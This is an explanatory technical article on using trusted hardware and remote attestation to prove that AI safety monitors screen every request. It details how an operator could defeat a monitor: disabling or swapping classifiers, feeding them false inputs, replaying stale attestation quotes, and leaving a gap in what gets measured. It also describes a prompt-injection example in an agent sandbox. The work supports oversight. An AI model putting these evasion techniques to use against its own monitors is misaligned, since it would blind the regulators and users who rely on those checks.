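# Protecting an AI serving monitor from a malicious operator with trusted hardware

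## What is being protected, and from whom?

A serving monitor is software that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions while the model answers requests, and can flag or block them. Companies run monitors to catch, for example, users who want help with weapons or computer crime. The monitor runs on servers the company owns or rents, and whoever administers those servers can normally switch it off without anyone outside noticing.

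Trusted hardware is a family of processor features that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and produce signed evidence of what that program is. Chip makers sell it mainly to customers who want to run private workloads in someone else's data centre. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) proposes reusing it for oversight. A company that can already prove to its users that it does not read their chats could use much the same means to prove to an auditor that every input passes through a safety classifier. She also lists many reasons why the proof might fail.

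For example, a company might serve one model on 1,000 servers and promise a regulator that a monitor screens every answer before a user sees it. The monitor is a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden content. The company is the operator, the party that controls the serving software and its settings. The regulator is the verifier, an outsider who wants evidence that the monitor is screening every answer. A user or a hired auditor could also be the verifier. The regulator has no staff in the data centre and knows only what the company chooses to send.

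### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a research assistant, built by an outside developer on the company's model, to find a method for making some chemical and e-mail the method to a colleague. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) divides such a service into five layers, and the request passes through most of them. The developer's application first assembles a prompt from its own standing instructions, the user's question and any documents it has retrieved. The prompt then goes to the company's gateway, which authenticates the caller, enforces rate limits and counts usage for billing. An input classifier usually processes the prompt here, before the model does.

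The inference runtime sits behind the gateway. It batches requests from many customers and runs them through the model on GPUs. An activation probe belongs in the runtime because it is a small classifier that reads the vectors passing between the model's layers. Those vectors normally exist only briefly in GPU memory, so the probe has to run on the GPU or receive copies from it. An output classifier reads the generated text as the text returns to the gateway.

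The e-mail needs a further check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, split an application's workflow into eight stages. The model returns a plan for using tools at stage four, and client software carries it out at stage five. An action monitor has to sit between these stages. Zhang and colleagues also propose that monitors check tool outputs for the expected fields and data types, and flag text that reads like a command where the application expects data. In many products the developer owns the software that executes tools, so an action monitor may sit outside the company's 1,000 servers and would not be covered by a promise about them.

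Monitors cost money to run, so an operator has an ordinary commercial reason to skimp on them. Zhou and colleagues report that an improved version of Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of input and output classifiers trained on synthetic examples, added 23.7% to the cost of inference. If hardware use rose in proportion to that cost, about 190 of the 1,000 servers would be used only for screening.

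Trusted hardware does not improve the quality of the screening. Zhou and colleagues cite tests in which Nasr and others bypassed all twelve of the jailbreak and prompt-injection defences they tried, most with success rates above 90%. A clever user could fool the agreed classifier even if a regulator had perfect evidence that it examined the answer.

### What the operator can do

An operator with full control of the serving software needs no hacking skill to get round its own monitor. It can:

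- disable the monitor, by starting the service with the classifier turned off or by letting it crash and carrying on without it;
- replace it with a program of the same name that passes everything, or raise the score at which it blocks;
- feed it false inputs, so that the classifier reads a harmless text while the user receives a different one;
- ignore its verdict and deliver the flagged answer anyway;
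- serve around it, by sending some customers to a server that has no classifier;
- edit its records before an auditor asks for them.

All six look like normal service from outside. There is some evidence that providers already depart from what they advertise. Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and others tested nine commercial providers of Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 of 31 endpoints produced answers with a different statistical distribution from the published weights. Compression or careless configuration can cause such a mismatch, as can deceit, and the audit tested models rather than monitors. Still, it shows that a service can differ from its description in ways that customers who read single answers can't detect. Gao's method also needed a public copy of the model for comparison, which a regulator examining a closed service may not have.

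Researchers have rarely studied this kind of operator. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, six treat the provider or an intermediary as the adversary, and only two of those cover providers that misreport what they serve.

### Why a software self-check fails

The regulator cannot rely on the monitor to check itself, because the company administers the operating system it runs on. Suppose the company offers a routine inside the monitor that hashes the monitor's own code every minute and sends out the result. The routine must ask the operating system for the code file, so the company can give it the genuine file while running a gutted version. The company can also keep an untouched copy of the monitor on a spare machine that answers all the regulator's queries and handles no customer traffic. If the routine signs its replies, the company can copy the signing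 key from memory, which an administrator can read, and sign whatever it likes. A second program that checks the first has the same weakness, because the company controls that one too.

A breach in one layer of a computer can undo the protections of every layer above it, according to *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture for remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, builds on the same idea. In it, claims about a layer normally come from the layer beneath. For example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then measures the operating system, but must be unable to change the read-only code's measurement of the bootloader.

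Such a chain is useful to the regulator only if it ends in something the operator cannot rewrite. Cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct could in principle avoid trusted hardware, but one system that Zhou and colleagues describe takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. These proofs are far too slow for live traffic, so the chain has to end in the chip.

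### The basic terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor designed so that privileged software outside it cannot read or alter it. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use inside a TEE, or change its code. A monitor most obviously needs the integrity of its code, but it also needs secrecy to keep its signing key from the operator. In common designs, the processor decrypts data from main memory, works on it inside the isolated region, and encrypts it again on the way out. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and the main examples are Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. None of these designs guarantees availability, since the host can stop the machine at any time.

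The root of trust is the hardware component and secret key that every later check depends on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, a small separate processor on the same die as the main cores. It starts before them, runs its own firmware and derives its signing key from fuses set at manufacture. AMD's certificates tie that key to a genuine chip. The verifier therefore has to place a lot of trust in AMD because, as Gloria Z points out, anyone who obtains a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can in principle sign a valid report about any software without having the chip.

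When a TEE loads code and settings, the hardware records a cryptographic hash of them, called a measurement. Changing one character of the input gives a different hash. If the company raises its classifier's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, the measurement changes, provided the threshold is among the settings the hardware hashes. The measurement doesn't show whether the software is any good. Asad and colleagues give the example of a backdoored image, which the chip measures as accurately as a clean one. The regulator therefore has to know beforehand which hash belongs to acceptable software.

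Attestation is a signed report of a TEE's measurement that a remote verifier can check, normally by sending a fresh challenge and tracing the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues define one role that appraises the evidence and another that makes a decision based on the appraisal. A regulator might fill both roles or leave the appraisal to an auditor. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the system that evidence can bear on, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes. A valid report from one server can inform that choice but does not determine it.

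The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is only the company's promise, the base includes the whole fleet and everyone with an administrator's password. A TEE shrinks it to the chip, the chip's firmware and whatever runs inside the protected region, which is still a lot of code if an entire operating system runs there. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, separates the manufacturer's part of this base from the user's part. It also warns that cloud firms often add their own firmware to the user's part, and that customers may be unable to inspect it.

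### Three adversaries

Confidential computing means running workloads in attested trusted execution environments (TEEs). It usually protects the owner of a virtual machine from the machine's host. In the example, the owner may be the adversary, which changes how useful the hardware is.

| Adversary | Writes the software inside the TEE | Runs the hypervisor | Holds the machine | Independent parties left |
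|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | No | Yes | Yes | AI company, chip maker |
| Provider renting machines | Yes | Only if it rents whole physical servers | No | Cloud host, chip maker |
| Provider owning machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chip maker |

In the hostile-host case, an honest AI company fears that its cloud host will tamper with the monitor. The host runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. Asad and colleagues assume that a hostile hypervisor can read and write any of the host's memory, choose which physical memory backs the guest virtual machine, inject interrupts, and pause or copy the guest at will. SEV-SNP aims to make most of these attacks fail or at least be detectable. The company wrote the protected software, so it knows which measurement to expect.

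When a dishonest provider rents its machines, it operates inside the boundary that the hardware protects. Asad and colleagues list the workload's own code among the things SEV-SNP trusts, which is sensible when the party at risk wrote that code but doesn't help when the adversary did. The encryption that keeps the machines' owner out also hides the provider's conduct from that owner. The regulator still benefits from the rental, because the hardware reports what the provider loaded, and the provider cannot easily attack a chip that another firm holds. Faking the evidence by physical means would require the two firms to collude.

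A provider that owns its machines can attack the hardware without an accomplice. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that even in the ordinary cloud case, the host and the hypervisor's operator are typically the same firm. The design assumes that this firm may misuse the hypervisor but will not carry out invasive attacks on the silicon. An AI company with its own data centre would be asking the regulator to make the same assumption about the company under inspection. ANSSI notes that hardware vendors explicitly leave physical attacks out of scope, and it advises customers not to rely on confidential computing where the provider may be hostile. Definitions of the scope also differ. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts monitoring of the memory bus among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address, whereas Asad and colleagues place devices inserted on that bus outside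 SEV-SNP's threat model. A verifier should therefore ask which physical attacks each product covers.

ANSSI is also sceptical of "confidential services", in which a provider runs its own software in a TEE on the customer's behalf. In its view, the provider stays in full control and the user can never meaningfully attest the service. Gloria Z is more hopeful, because the designs she has studied, from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil, pair attestation with public logs of software releases or ways to audit the code. ANSSI's objection holds if the company gives the regulator only a hash, because the regulator then cannot learn what the measured code does. The objection is much weaker if the regulator also gets the source and a way to rebuild the program from it, although the regulator must then find people able to read the source.

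All of this depends on the company taking part. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic and hardware defences against a provider and found none that customers could adopt without the provider's cooperation. A customer cannot turn on a TEE in someone else's data centre or check its attestation unless the provider allows it. In the example, attestation would therefore have to be a condition of the promise. The standards and regulations that Zhou and colleagues compared, including the EU AI Act, do not require providers to let customers verify even which model processed a request.

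### Five properties to test

Computer security has an old model for a check that nobody can get round. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, asks for a reference monitor, a mechanism that enforces an operating system's rules on access. It must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Whoever installs such a mechanism usually wants it to work. The regulator cannot assume that of the company, and needs evidence of five separate properties:

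1. Identity: the server loaded the agreed monitor with the agreed settings. A substitute classifier or an altered threshold breaks this.
2. Run-time integrity: what the server loaded stays unaltered while it runs. Gloria Z warns that an operating system compromised after start-up could modify programs, swap shared libraries or change configuration files, all without disturbing the launch measurement.
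3. Enforcement: the monitor judged the response that the user was due to receive, and its verdict decided whether the response went out. False inputs and ignored verdicts break enforcement even when every hash is correct.
4. Coverage: no response leaves the service without passing the monitor. Gloria Z observes that a hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with no monitoring in it, and that the isolation between the two keeps each from detecting the other. If ten of the 1,000 servers answer customers this way, the remaining 990 still produce flawless reports.
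5. A durable record: the verifier can establish months later what the monitor decided, and any deletion or alteration shows. An attestation describes a machine around the time of the check, while the company's promise covers every answer it gives.

Gloria Z uses a coarser division, in which any declarations a data centre makes about its workloads should be accurate, compliant with policy and complete. She regards gaps in what the hardware measures as a hard but familiar engineering problem with known remedies. She counts completeness, which corresponds to coverage, among the problems that nobody yet has a settled design for.

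## How can an outsider check which monitor was loaded?

Remote attestation is the standard way to check a monitor's identity. Suppose the company runs its serving software and classifier inside a confidential virtual machine on each of its 1,000 servers, and the regulator wants to check one of them. Intel's TDX is one example of how the check works.

### How TDX records what a server loads

The hypervisor builds the virtual machine by copying in one page of memory at a time. The regulator doesn't trust the hypervisor, so something else has to record what it loads. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how this is done by the TDX Module, Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor. The module hashes each page's address and then its contents in 256-byte blocks, and folds every result into a 48-byte register called MRTD. If the hypervisor alters or skips a page, the register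 ends up with a different value. Once the hypervisor finalises the register, nothing can change it while the virtual machine exists.

These first pages hold only the virtual firmware, the program that starts the operating system, so MRTD alone tells the regulator nothing about the monitor. Everything else goes into four run-time registers, numbered 0 to 3, which start at zero. Software inside the virtual machine hashes each item before using it and submits the hash as an event. The TDX Module then updates the chosen register:

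new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ event)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The firmware records its own configuration in register 0. Register 1 covers the operating-system kernel, the start-up arguments and the initial file system, and register 2 is meant for applications such as the monitor.

If the start-up software records the monitor's program p and then its weights w, register 2 ends at SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ p) ‖ w). Different weights give a different value, and the company has no practical way to compute a later event that would restore the expected value. It also can't delete a recorded event. A program that takes control late in start-up therefore can't hide what loaded before it.

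However, the formula only records what software submits to it. The company's start-up program could submit the hash of the genuine classifier and then load a different one, and register 2 would still hold the expected value. To rule this out, the regulator has to examine the start-up program, whose hash should be in register 1.

### From report to signed quote

When the regulator asks for evidence, a program inside the virtual machine requests a report from the TDX Module. The report contains the five register values, the virtual machine's configuration, the version of the TDX Module and 64 bytes chosen by the requesting program. The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, a checksum computed with a secret key. Only the same processor can check this code, so a remote regulator cannot verify the report.

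Intel's Quoting Enclave, a separate program on the server, turns the report into a quote that anyone can check. The enclave verifies the report's authentication code and then signs the report with its own attestation key. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, traces the certificates behind that signature. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with the platform's key. Intel certifies that key, and the chain ends at Intel's certificate authority.

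The regulator then makes five checks:

1. The signatures lead back to Intel's root certificate.
2. Intel has revoked none of the keys in the chain.
3. The firmware and the TDX Module are recent enough to include known security fixes.
4. The 64-byte field contains what the regulator expects.
5. The register values match a set of reference values that the regulator already holds.

Intel supplies the certificates, revocation lists and version information for the first three checks and leaves the rest to the verifier. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Intel's infrastructure confirms that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform, and customers must judge the report's content against their own policy. A regulator with no reference values would learn little more than that the company owns real Intel chips. Even if every check passes, someone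 could have forged the report with a stolen signing key. The quote also covers only the processor's side of the server, so a GPU needs its own attestation.

### Who signs on AMD and Amazon hardware

In AMD SEV-SNP, the chip's security processor hashes the virtual machine's initial pages into a single launch digest. Asad and colleagues explain that in a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up arguments and the processor's starting state. It does not cover anything the virtual machine later loads from a disk or the network. AMD's report has no equivalent of Intel's run-time registers, so the company must either put the monitor in the initial image or use start-up code that the digest covers to check the monitor before running it.

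The security processor signs the report with a chip-specific key, which AMD certifies, so there is no separate quoting program. Cloud providers that prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using can enrol for another kind of key, whose certificates omit the chip's identity. Both kinds show that the hardware is genuine. A regulator that wants to count servers should insist on the chip-specific key, because otherwise it can't tell whether 1,000 reports came from 1,000 chips.

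AWS Nitro Enclaves are Amazon's isolated virtual machines. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attestation generally traces back to the platform's vendor. For Nitro, that vendor is Amazon, which also owns the machines. When an AI company rents Intel or AMD servers, one firm holds the hardware and another vouches for it. With Nitro, the regulator has to trust Amazon for both. This may be acceptable when the company under inspection is Amazon's tenant, but if Amazon were serving its own model, no independent party would vouch for the hardware.

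### Tying the evidence to a moment and a connection

A genuine quote can be out of date. The company could save one on Monday, remove the monitor on Tuesday and send Monday's quote to anyone who asks. To prevent this, the regulator sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the virtual machine places it in the 64-byte field before requesting the report. An old quote will contain the wrong number. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, rated the lack of freshness guarantees in WhatsApp's attestation as a high-severity flaw.

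The nonce shows that the report is recent, but the server may have loaded the software described in it weeks earlier. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that attacks on the running software leave no trace in such a report. The company could also restart a server with different software between two checks, and quarterly checks would give it plenty of time to do so.

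A company can still return a fresh quote from the wrong machine by forwarding every challenge to a clean spare server, just as it can to defeat a software self-check. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes the usual defence. The server generates a new pair of public and private keys inside the virtual machine and puts a hash of the public key in the 64-byte field, which the quote's signature covers. When a client connects, the server presents the same public key in the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted web connection. The client hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the quote. If the private key has never left the virtual machine, the connection must end inside the machine that the quote describes.

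*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) puts the quote, Intel's certificates and the revocation lists in the server's TLS certificate, so a client has all the evidence it needs while connecting. The virtual machine can hash the key and a nonce together, so the 64 bytes can commit to both.

This defence is designed for a client that trusts the attested software but not the host. In the regulator's case, the company wrote that software. If the software copies its private key to an unmonitored server, that server can present the original server's quote and pass every check, so whoever reviews the monitor's code must also review how it handles keys. The evidence also applies only to a single connection. The regulator learns where its own test traffic ends, but a customer learns where theirs ends only if their own app makes the check.

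### A gap in the measurement

Suppose the company does all of this properly, and its start-up program hashes the monitor's code and weights into register 2 before starting the monitor. The monitor then reads a settings file from a disk that the host supplies. If the file has the line `enforce = true`, the monitor blocks the answers it flags, but with `enforce = false` it only counts them.

| Item | Where TDX records it | Result if the company changes it |
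|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | Quote stops matching |
| Kernel and start-up arguments | Register 1 | Quote stops matching |
| Monitor's code and weights | Register 2 | Quote stops matching |
| The `enforce` setting | Nowhere | Quote still matches |

The regulator approves the register values on Monday. On Tuesday the company changes `true` to `false` and restarts the server. The server loads the same code, so all five registers end at the same values. The regulator still receives a genuine, fresh quote over the right connection, but customers now receive every answer that the classifier flagged. The company does not need to break the hash function or attack the chip.

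Gloria Z considers gaps of this kind perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports one in WhatsApp's system, which loaded files containing environment variables, a common way to pass settings to a program, after it had taken the measurement. *Kettle* (2026), a system for building software inside a TEE, measures the kernel's start-up arguments to avoid such a gap, because the host could otherwise change them between builds without anyone noticing.

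The rule that Gloria Z proposes is that the measurement must cover every component that influences the result. For the company's monitor, the list would include:

- the kernel and its start-up arguments;
- the monitor's program and the shared libraries it uses;
- the classifier's weights;
- the blocking threshold and the list of forbidden categories;
- the setting that decides what happens to an answer when the classifier crashes or takes too long.

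If a monitor is a language model that follows written instructions, the list should include those instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The agency's evidence identifies the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt template, so an auditor can tell whether someone has swapped the rubric.

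Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme for hashing weights can give two models with very different behaviour the same hash. A scheme can go wrong by leaving the order of the values unclear, or by hashing the weights before the server has compressed them into the form it will use. In the second case, the regulator's reference value describes a file that the server then alters.

The start-up program could close the gap in the example by hashing the settings file into register 2. According to Gloria Z, Tinfoil instead commits to a configuration file in the measured start-up arguments, and a small program that runs first enforces the file's requirements. For a whole disk, *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that arranges hashes of all the disk's blocks in a tree. If the start-up arguments include the hash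 at the top of the tree, a single measured value covers every file on the disk.

Some settings can safely stay outside the measurement if measured code limits them. A monitor that rejects any blocking threshold above 0.5 can read the threshold from an ordinary file, because the company can then only make the monitor stricter. An over-strict monitor would annoy customers, but the company would still be keeping its promise to the regulator.

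### From a hash to source code

A complete measurement is still only a 48-byte number, and the regulator needs to know what software produces it. With a reproducible build, the same source code, compiler and build settings always yield a bit-for-bit identical program. An auditor can read the monitor's source, build it on their own computer, compute the expected measurement and compare it with the quote. This prevents the company from showing the auditor clean source code while running something else.

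Very few TEE projects let an outsider check which software was loaded. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments and could reproduce the measurements of only ten. Eighty-eight had not published both the source code and a reference to compare it with. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with the developers' help.

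In their case studies, Wilde and colleagues found no inherently hard technical barriers to reproducing a build. One project's measurement depended on the name of the folder in which Microsoft had built it. Another project's measurement matched only after the researchers copied the release environment exactly, including an operating system different from the documented one. Two others generated a new security certificate in every build, which changed the hash. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for reproducible building succeeded, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system. But ten of the twelve developers the researchers interviewed did not make reproducibility a priority.

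Most projects in the sample used SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs. Only three used TDX, and none of those was fully reproducible. In one, the initial measurement and one run-time register matched the published release, but the other three registers did not, and the researchers could not establish why. An AI company's serving software is probably larger than most of these projects and is usually closed, so it would be harder to reproduce. But a company whose licence depended on a matching hash would have a motive to make its software reproducible that most of these developers lacked.

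If the company can't make a build reproducible, it can attest the build itself. Kettle starts the build environment inside a confidential virtual machine with a measured launch, so a verifier can confirm which build system produced the program. The auditor then doesn't have to rebuild anything, but depends on trusted hardware for both the build and the service.

An auditor can read source code and see whether it sends flagged answers to the wrong place, but nobody can read a classifier's several billion weights and see which requests it will let through. With either method, the auditor therefore has to test the classifier and then use the hash to check that the company deploys the version that passed.

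### Who approves an update?

A monitor needs regular updates. The company may retrain its classifier every time users discover a new trick, and each retraining changes the hash.

The easiest policy would be to accept any version with a valid release signature, but this protects outsiders only if they trust whoever holds the signing key. AMD's hardware supports a form of this policy. Before launch, the owner of a virtual machine can sign an Identity Block, a short statement of the expected measurement. The security processor will not complete the launch if the measurement differs, and later reports include a hash of the owner's signing key. Asad and colleagues note that verifiers can then keep a list of trusted signers instead of tracking every version. This works well for a bank that signs its own software and worries about its cloud host. But if the AI company holds the signing key, it could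 sign a monitor that blocks nothing, and the signature would show only that the company approved it.

Pinned hashes are the strictest alternative. The regulator keeps a list of approved measurements and rejects everything else. Xie and colleagues set out the order of work for software that handles model traffic: audit the source, reproduce the build, pin the resulting measurement, and only then rely on attestation. The company can't change the software without approval, so even an urgent security fix has to wait until someone at the regulator is available. The regulator also has to remove old versions with known weaknesses from the list, or the company could go back to them. Because 1,000 servers can't all be updated at the same instant, the regulator has to accept both the old and the new version for a while.

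A public log is faster. The company publishes each build's measurement in an append-only log before using it, and the regulator rejects any server whose measurement is missing. The log's cryptographic proofs, as Xie and colleagues describe them, let readers check that an entry is in the log and that two readers see the same history. The company then can't secretly give one customer a special build. WhatsApp's system uses such proofs for its TEE images and language-model prompts, according to the scope of an audit by the security firm NCC Group (2025).

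However, the company can publish a useless monitor in the log as easily as a good one, so the record helps only if someone competent examines it soon afterwards. If the company publishes hashes without source code, readers can see when the monitor changed but not how.

Third-party approval suits a company that won't publish its monitor, perhaps because users would study it for weaknesses. An independent auditor inspects the code in private and signs the measurement, and the regulator checks for the auditor's signature. On AMD hardware the auditor could hold the key that signs the Identity Block. The company could launch a server without this optional block, so the regulator would have to check every attestation report for the key's hash.

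*Attestable Audit* (2026) runs the audit itself inside a TEE. The vendor sends the verifier a proof that the program has certain properties, in place of a reference hash. In one of the paper's examples, the program is a private script on an ordinary Linux server. Linux hashes the script as it loads, and a separate security chip signs the record. Because the company administers the operating system that does the hashing, a regulator should ask for the paper's stronger variant, in which Linux runs inside a confidential virtual machine and the signing component is isolated from it. The proof must also cover the properties the regulator needs to check, since a proof that the monitor never stores user data, for example, would not show the regulator what it blocks.

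For checking the company's promise, it seems most workable to have an auditor approve each version of the monitor for a limited period and a public log record both the version and the approval. The regulator could let an urgent fix run for a few days with only a log entry, provided the auditor examined it afterwards. A dishonest company could use those days to run a version the auditor would reject, but it would have to leave a permanent public record of that version.

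### What a valid quote establishes

If every check passes, the regulator knows that a genuine chip with known firmware started a virtual machine from a particular set of bytes, and that this machine holds the key to a particular connection. If the measurement is also complete, the build reproducible and the auditor careful, the regulator knows which monitor those bytes contain.

The outsider still does not know how well the monitor works. Suppose the approved classifier catches almost every request for weapons advice in English but misses half of those in Portuguese. All 1,000 servers would produce valid quotes while answering the Portuguese requests that the classifier missed.

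## Does attestation show that the monitor judged a given response?

A valid quote shows what a server loaded, but the regulator also needs to know what the server did next. Suppose a server loads the approved classifier on Monday and a customer receives an answer from it on Thursday. Since Monday, the serving software may have sent the classifier every answer, no answers, or harmless text in place of the real answers, and the quote would look the same in each case.

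An auditor can find some of these failures by reading the source code, such as a line that skips the classifier when the server is busy. But running software can also depart from its source code. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow often contain exploitable flaws. An attacker who uses one can replace a model's weights after the start-up code has hashed them, or make the program skip the classifier, without changing any measurement. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness on phones, where Apple's and Google's attestation services check an app around the time it loads but not its later behaviour.

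### Signing each response

One remedy is to produce evidence for every response. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents. "Guardrail" is their word for a monitor, and their adversary is a developer who advertises one and then skips or misconfigures it. The system works in four steps:

1. The developer starts a public wrapper program inside a TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, so the measurement covers both.
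2. The wrapper loads the developer's agent, which stays private and unmeasured.
3. The agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs all pass through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to them.
4. When the response r to an input x is ready, the wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests an attestation that contains d.

The user already has x and r, so they can recompute the hash. They also check the attestation's signature and measurement as usual. The signature shows that a particular program committed to this input and this response. Anyone who reads the program can see that it signs only after the guardrail has run. If the program has no exploitable bugs, the guardrail must have processed this response. The hash no longer matches if the developer alters the response afterwards.

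Jin and colleagues tested the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on services such as Telegram. The enclave slowed every stage:

| Stage | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier (Llama Guard 3) | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to safety test prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact checker (Loki) | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
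| Response to factual questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. Each attestation added about 100 ms, and the user needed 5 ms to verify it. The hourly cost rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192, because an enclave holds its whole runtime in memory and needs a larger machine. The baseline was a very small virtual machine, so a company that already runs large servers would probably not see the same multiple.

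The researchers also tested tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work, but a resourceful attacker would instead try to make the genuine wrapper sign a response that the guardrail had not properly judged.

The agent is not measured, and if it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code.

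A bigger problem is that the classifier ran outside the enclave in the experiments. The wrapper inside the enclave requested verdicts from Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to many models. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but not which weights produced the verdict. If the AI company in the example hosted that service itself, it could substitute a model that approves everything, and every proof would still pass verification. As with any Nitro enclave, users also have to trust Amazon.

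What an attestation shows also depends on which data the hash covers. In one version, the agent requests attestations by calling a tool, and the signed data leaves out the user's input. In the published demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the signed answer begins with "No". Since the question isn't signed, the developer could later show the same signed answer under a different one.

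### Did the classifier produce the verdict?

Proof-of-Guardrail relies on the wrapper continuing to behave as its source code specifies. EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam and colleagues built for Intel TDX, tests part of that assumption while the program runs. It adapts proof of execution, a technique from small embedded devices. The technique requires evidence that a requested operation ran and that nothing else affected its output.

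Suppose the operation is the company's classifier, which takes a draft answer as input and outputs a verdict. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that almost every write to memory goes through a small checker in the virtual machine's firmware. The checker also inspects indirect calls, which jump to an address the program computes as it runs. Attackers often hijack these calls. The checker tracks which addresses belong to the classifier and where the verdict is stored. If other code tries to overwrite the classifier's "unsafe" with "safe", the checker blocks the write and records a violation.

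The record consists of four flags, which show whether the operation began, whether it finished, whether all memory writes were permitted, and whether all indirect calls were permitted. The checker puts the flags into the attestation report with the input and output, and the verifier accepts the result only if all four equal 1. The researchers formally verified the functions that make these decisions, but not the whole checker.

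Requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Each checked write adds about half a microsecond whatever the program is doing, so a network that writes often and computes little slows down most. In the worst case, a request took 3.73 times as long.

EVOLVE can't yet protect a classifier like the company's. The largest model tested took up 29 megabytes and ran on an ordinary processor. A classifier with several billion parameters is hundreds of times larger and normally runs on a GPU, where the checker can't detect memory writes. GPU drivers also need an operating-system kernel, but the prototype runs programs directly on the firmware without one.

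EVOLVE is also designed to stop an attacker who controls the host or exploits a bug in the protected program. The company writes the program, so it can defeat the monitor without exploiting a bug. If its "classifier" returns "safe" for everything, all four flags will still correctly equal 1. The flags also don't show whether an "unsafe" verdict stops the answer. To learn that, the auditor must still read the code that releases answers to customers.

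### Checking an agent's actions against a policy

Checking one output is not enough for an agent that takes many steps. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where regulators can observe an AI system before it goes on sale. Its central component is an action monitor inside a TEE.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to fetch product reviews, summarise them and e-mail the summary. A planner model reads only the user's prompt and writes a policy manifest, which lists the expected tool calls in order, the privacy laws that apply, the permitted system calls (requests to the operating system) and conditions for stopping, such as a timeout. A separate executor model then carries out the task. It has to read the reviews, and one of them might contain hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger.

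Before each tool call, a reference monitor compares the hash of the proposed call with the hash of the call planned for that step. The call to send the files doesn't match, so the reference monitor blocks it. For legal questions, it uses a judge model to decide whether a disclosure complies with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, or HIPAA, the American law on health records. An execution graph records every call and decision in entries linked by hashes, and one hardware attestation covers the whole graph.

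Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 cases based on a prompt-injection benchmark, with simulated tools that returned placeholder results. The exact comparisons blocked every unplanned tool call. The judge stopped all the unlawful disclosures with two of the three executor models, but 81.8% with the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures.

System calls made from inside a tool are harder to catch because they don't pass through the reference monitor. In 100 cases, the reference monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorised system calls, and adding Linux's own sandboxing raised this to 100%. However, the attestation doesn't directly show that the Linux filters were installed. Duddu and colleagues propose hashing the filters into one of TDX's run-time registers, but have not yet done so.

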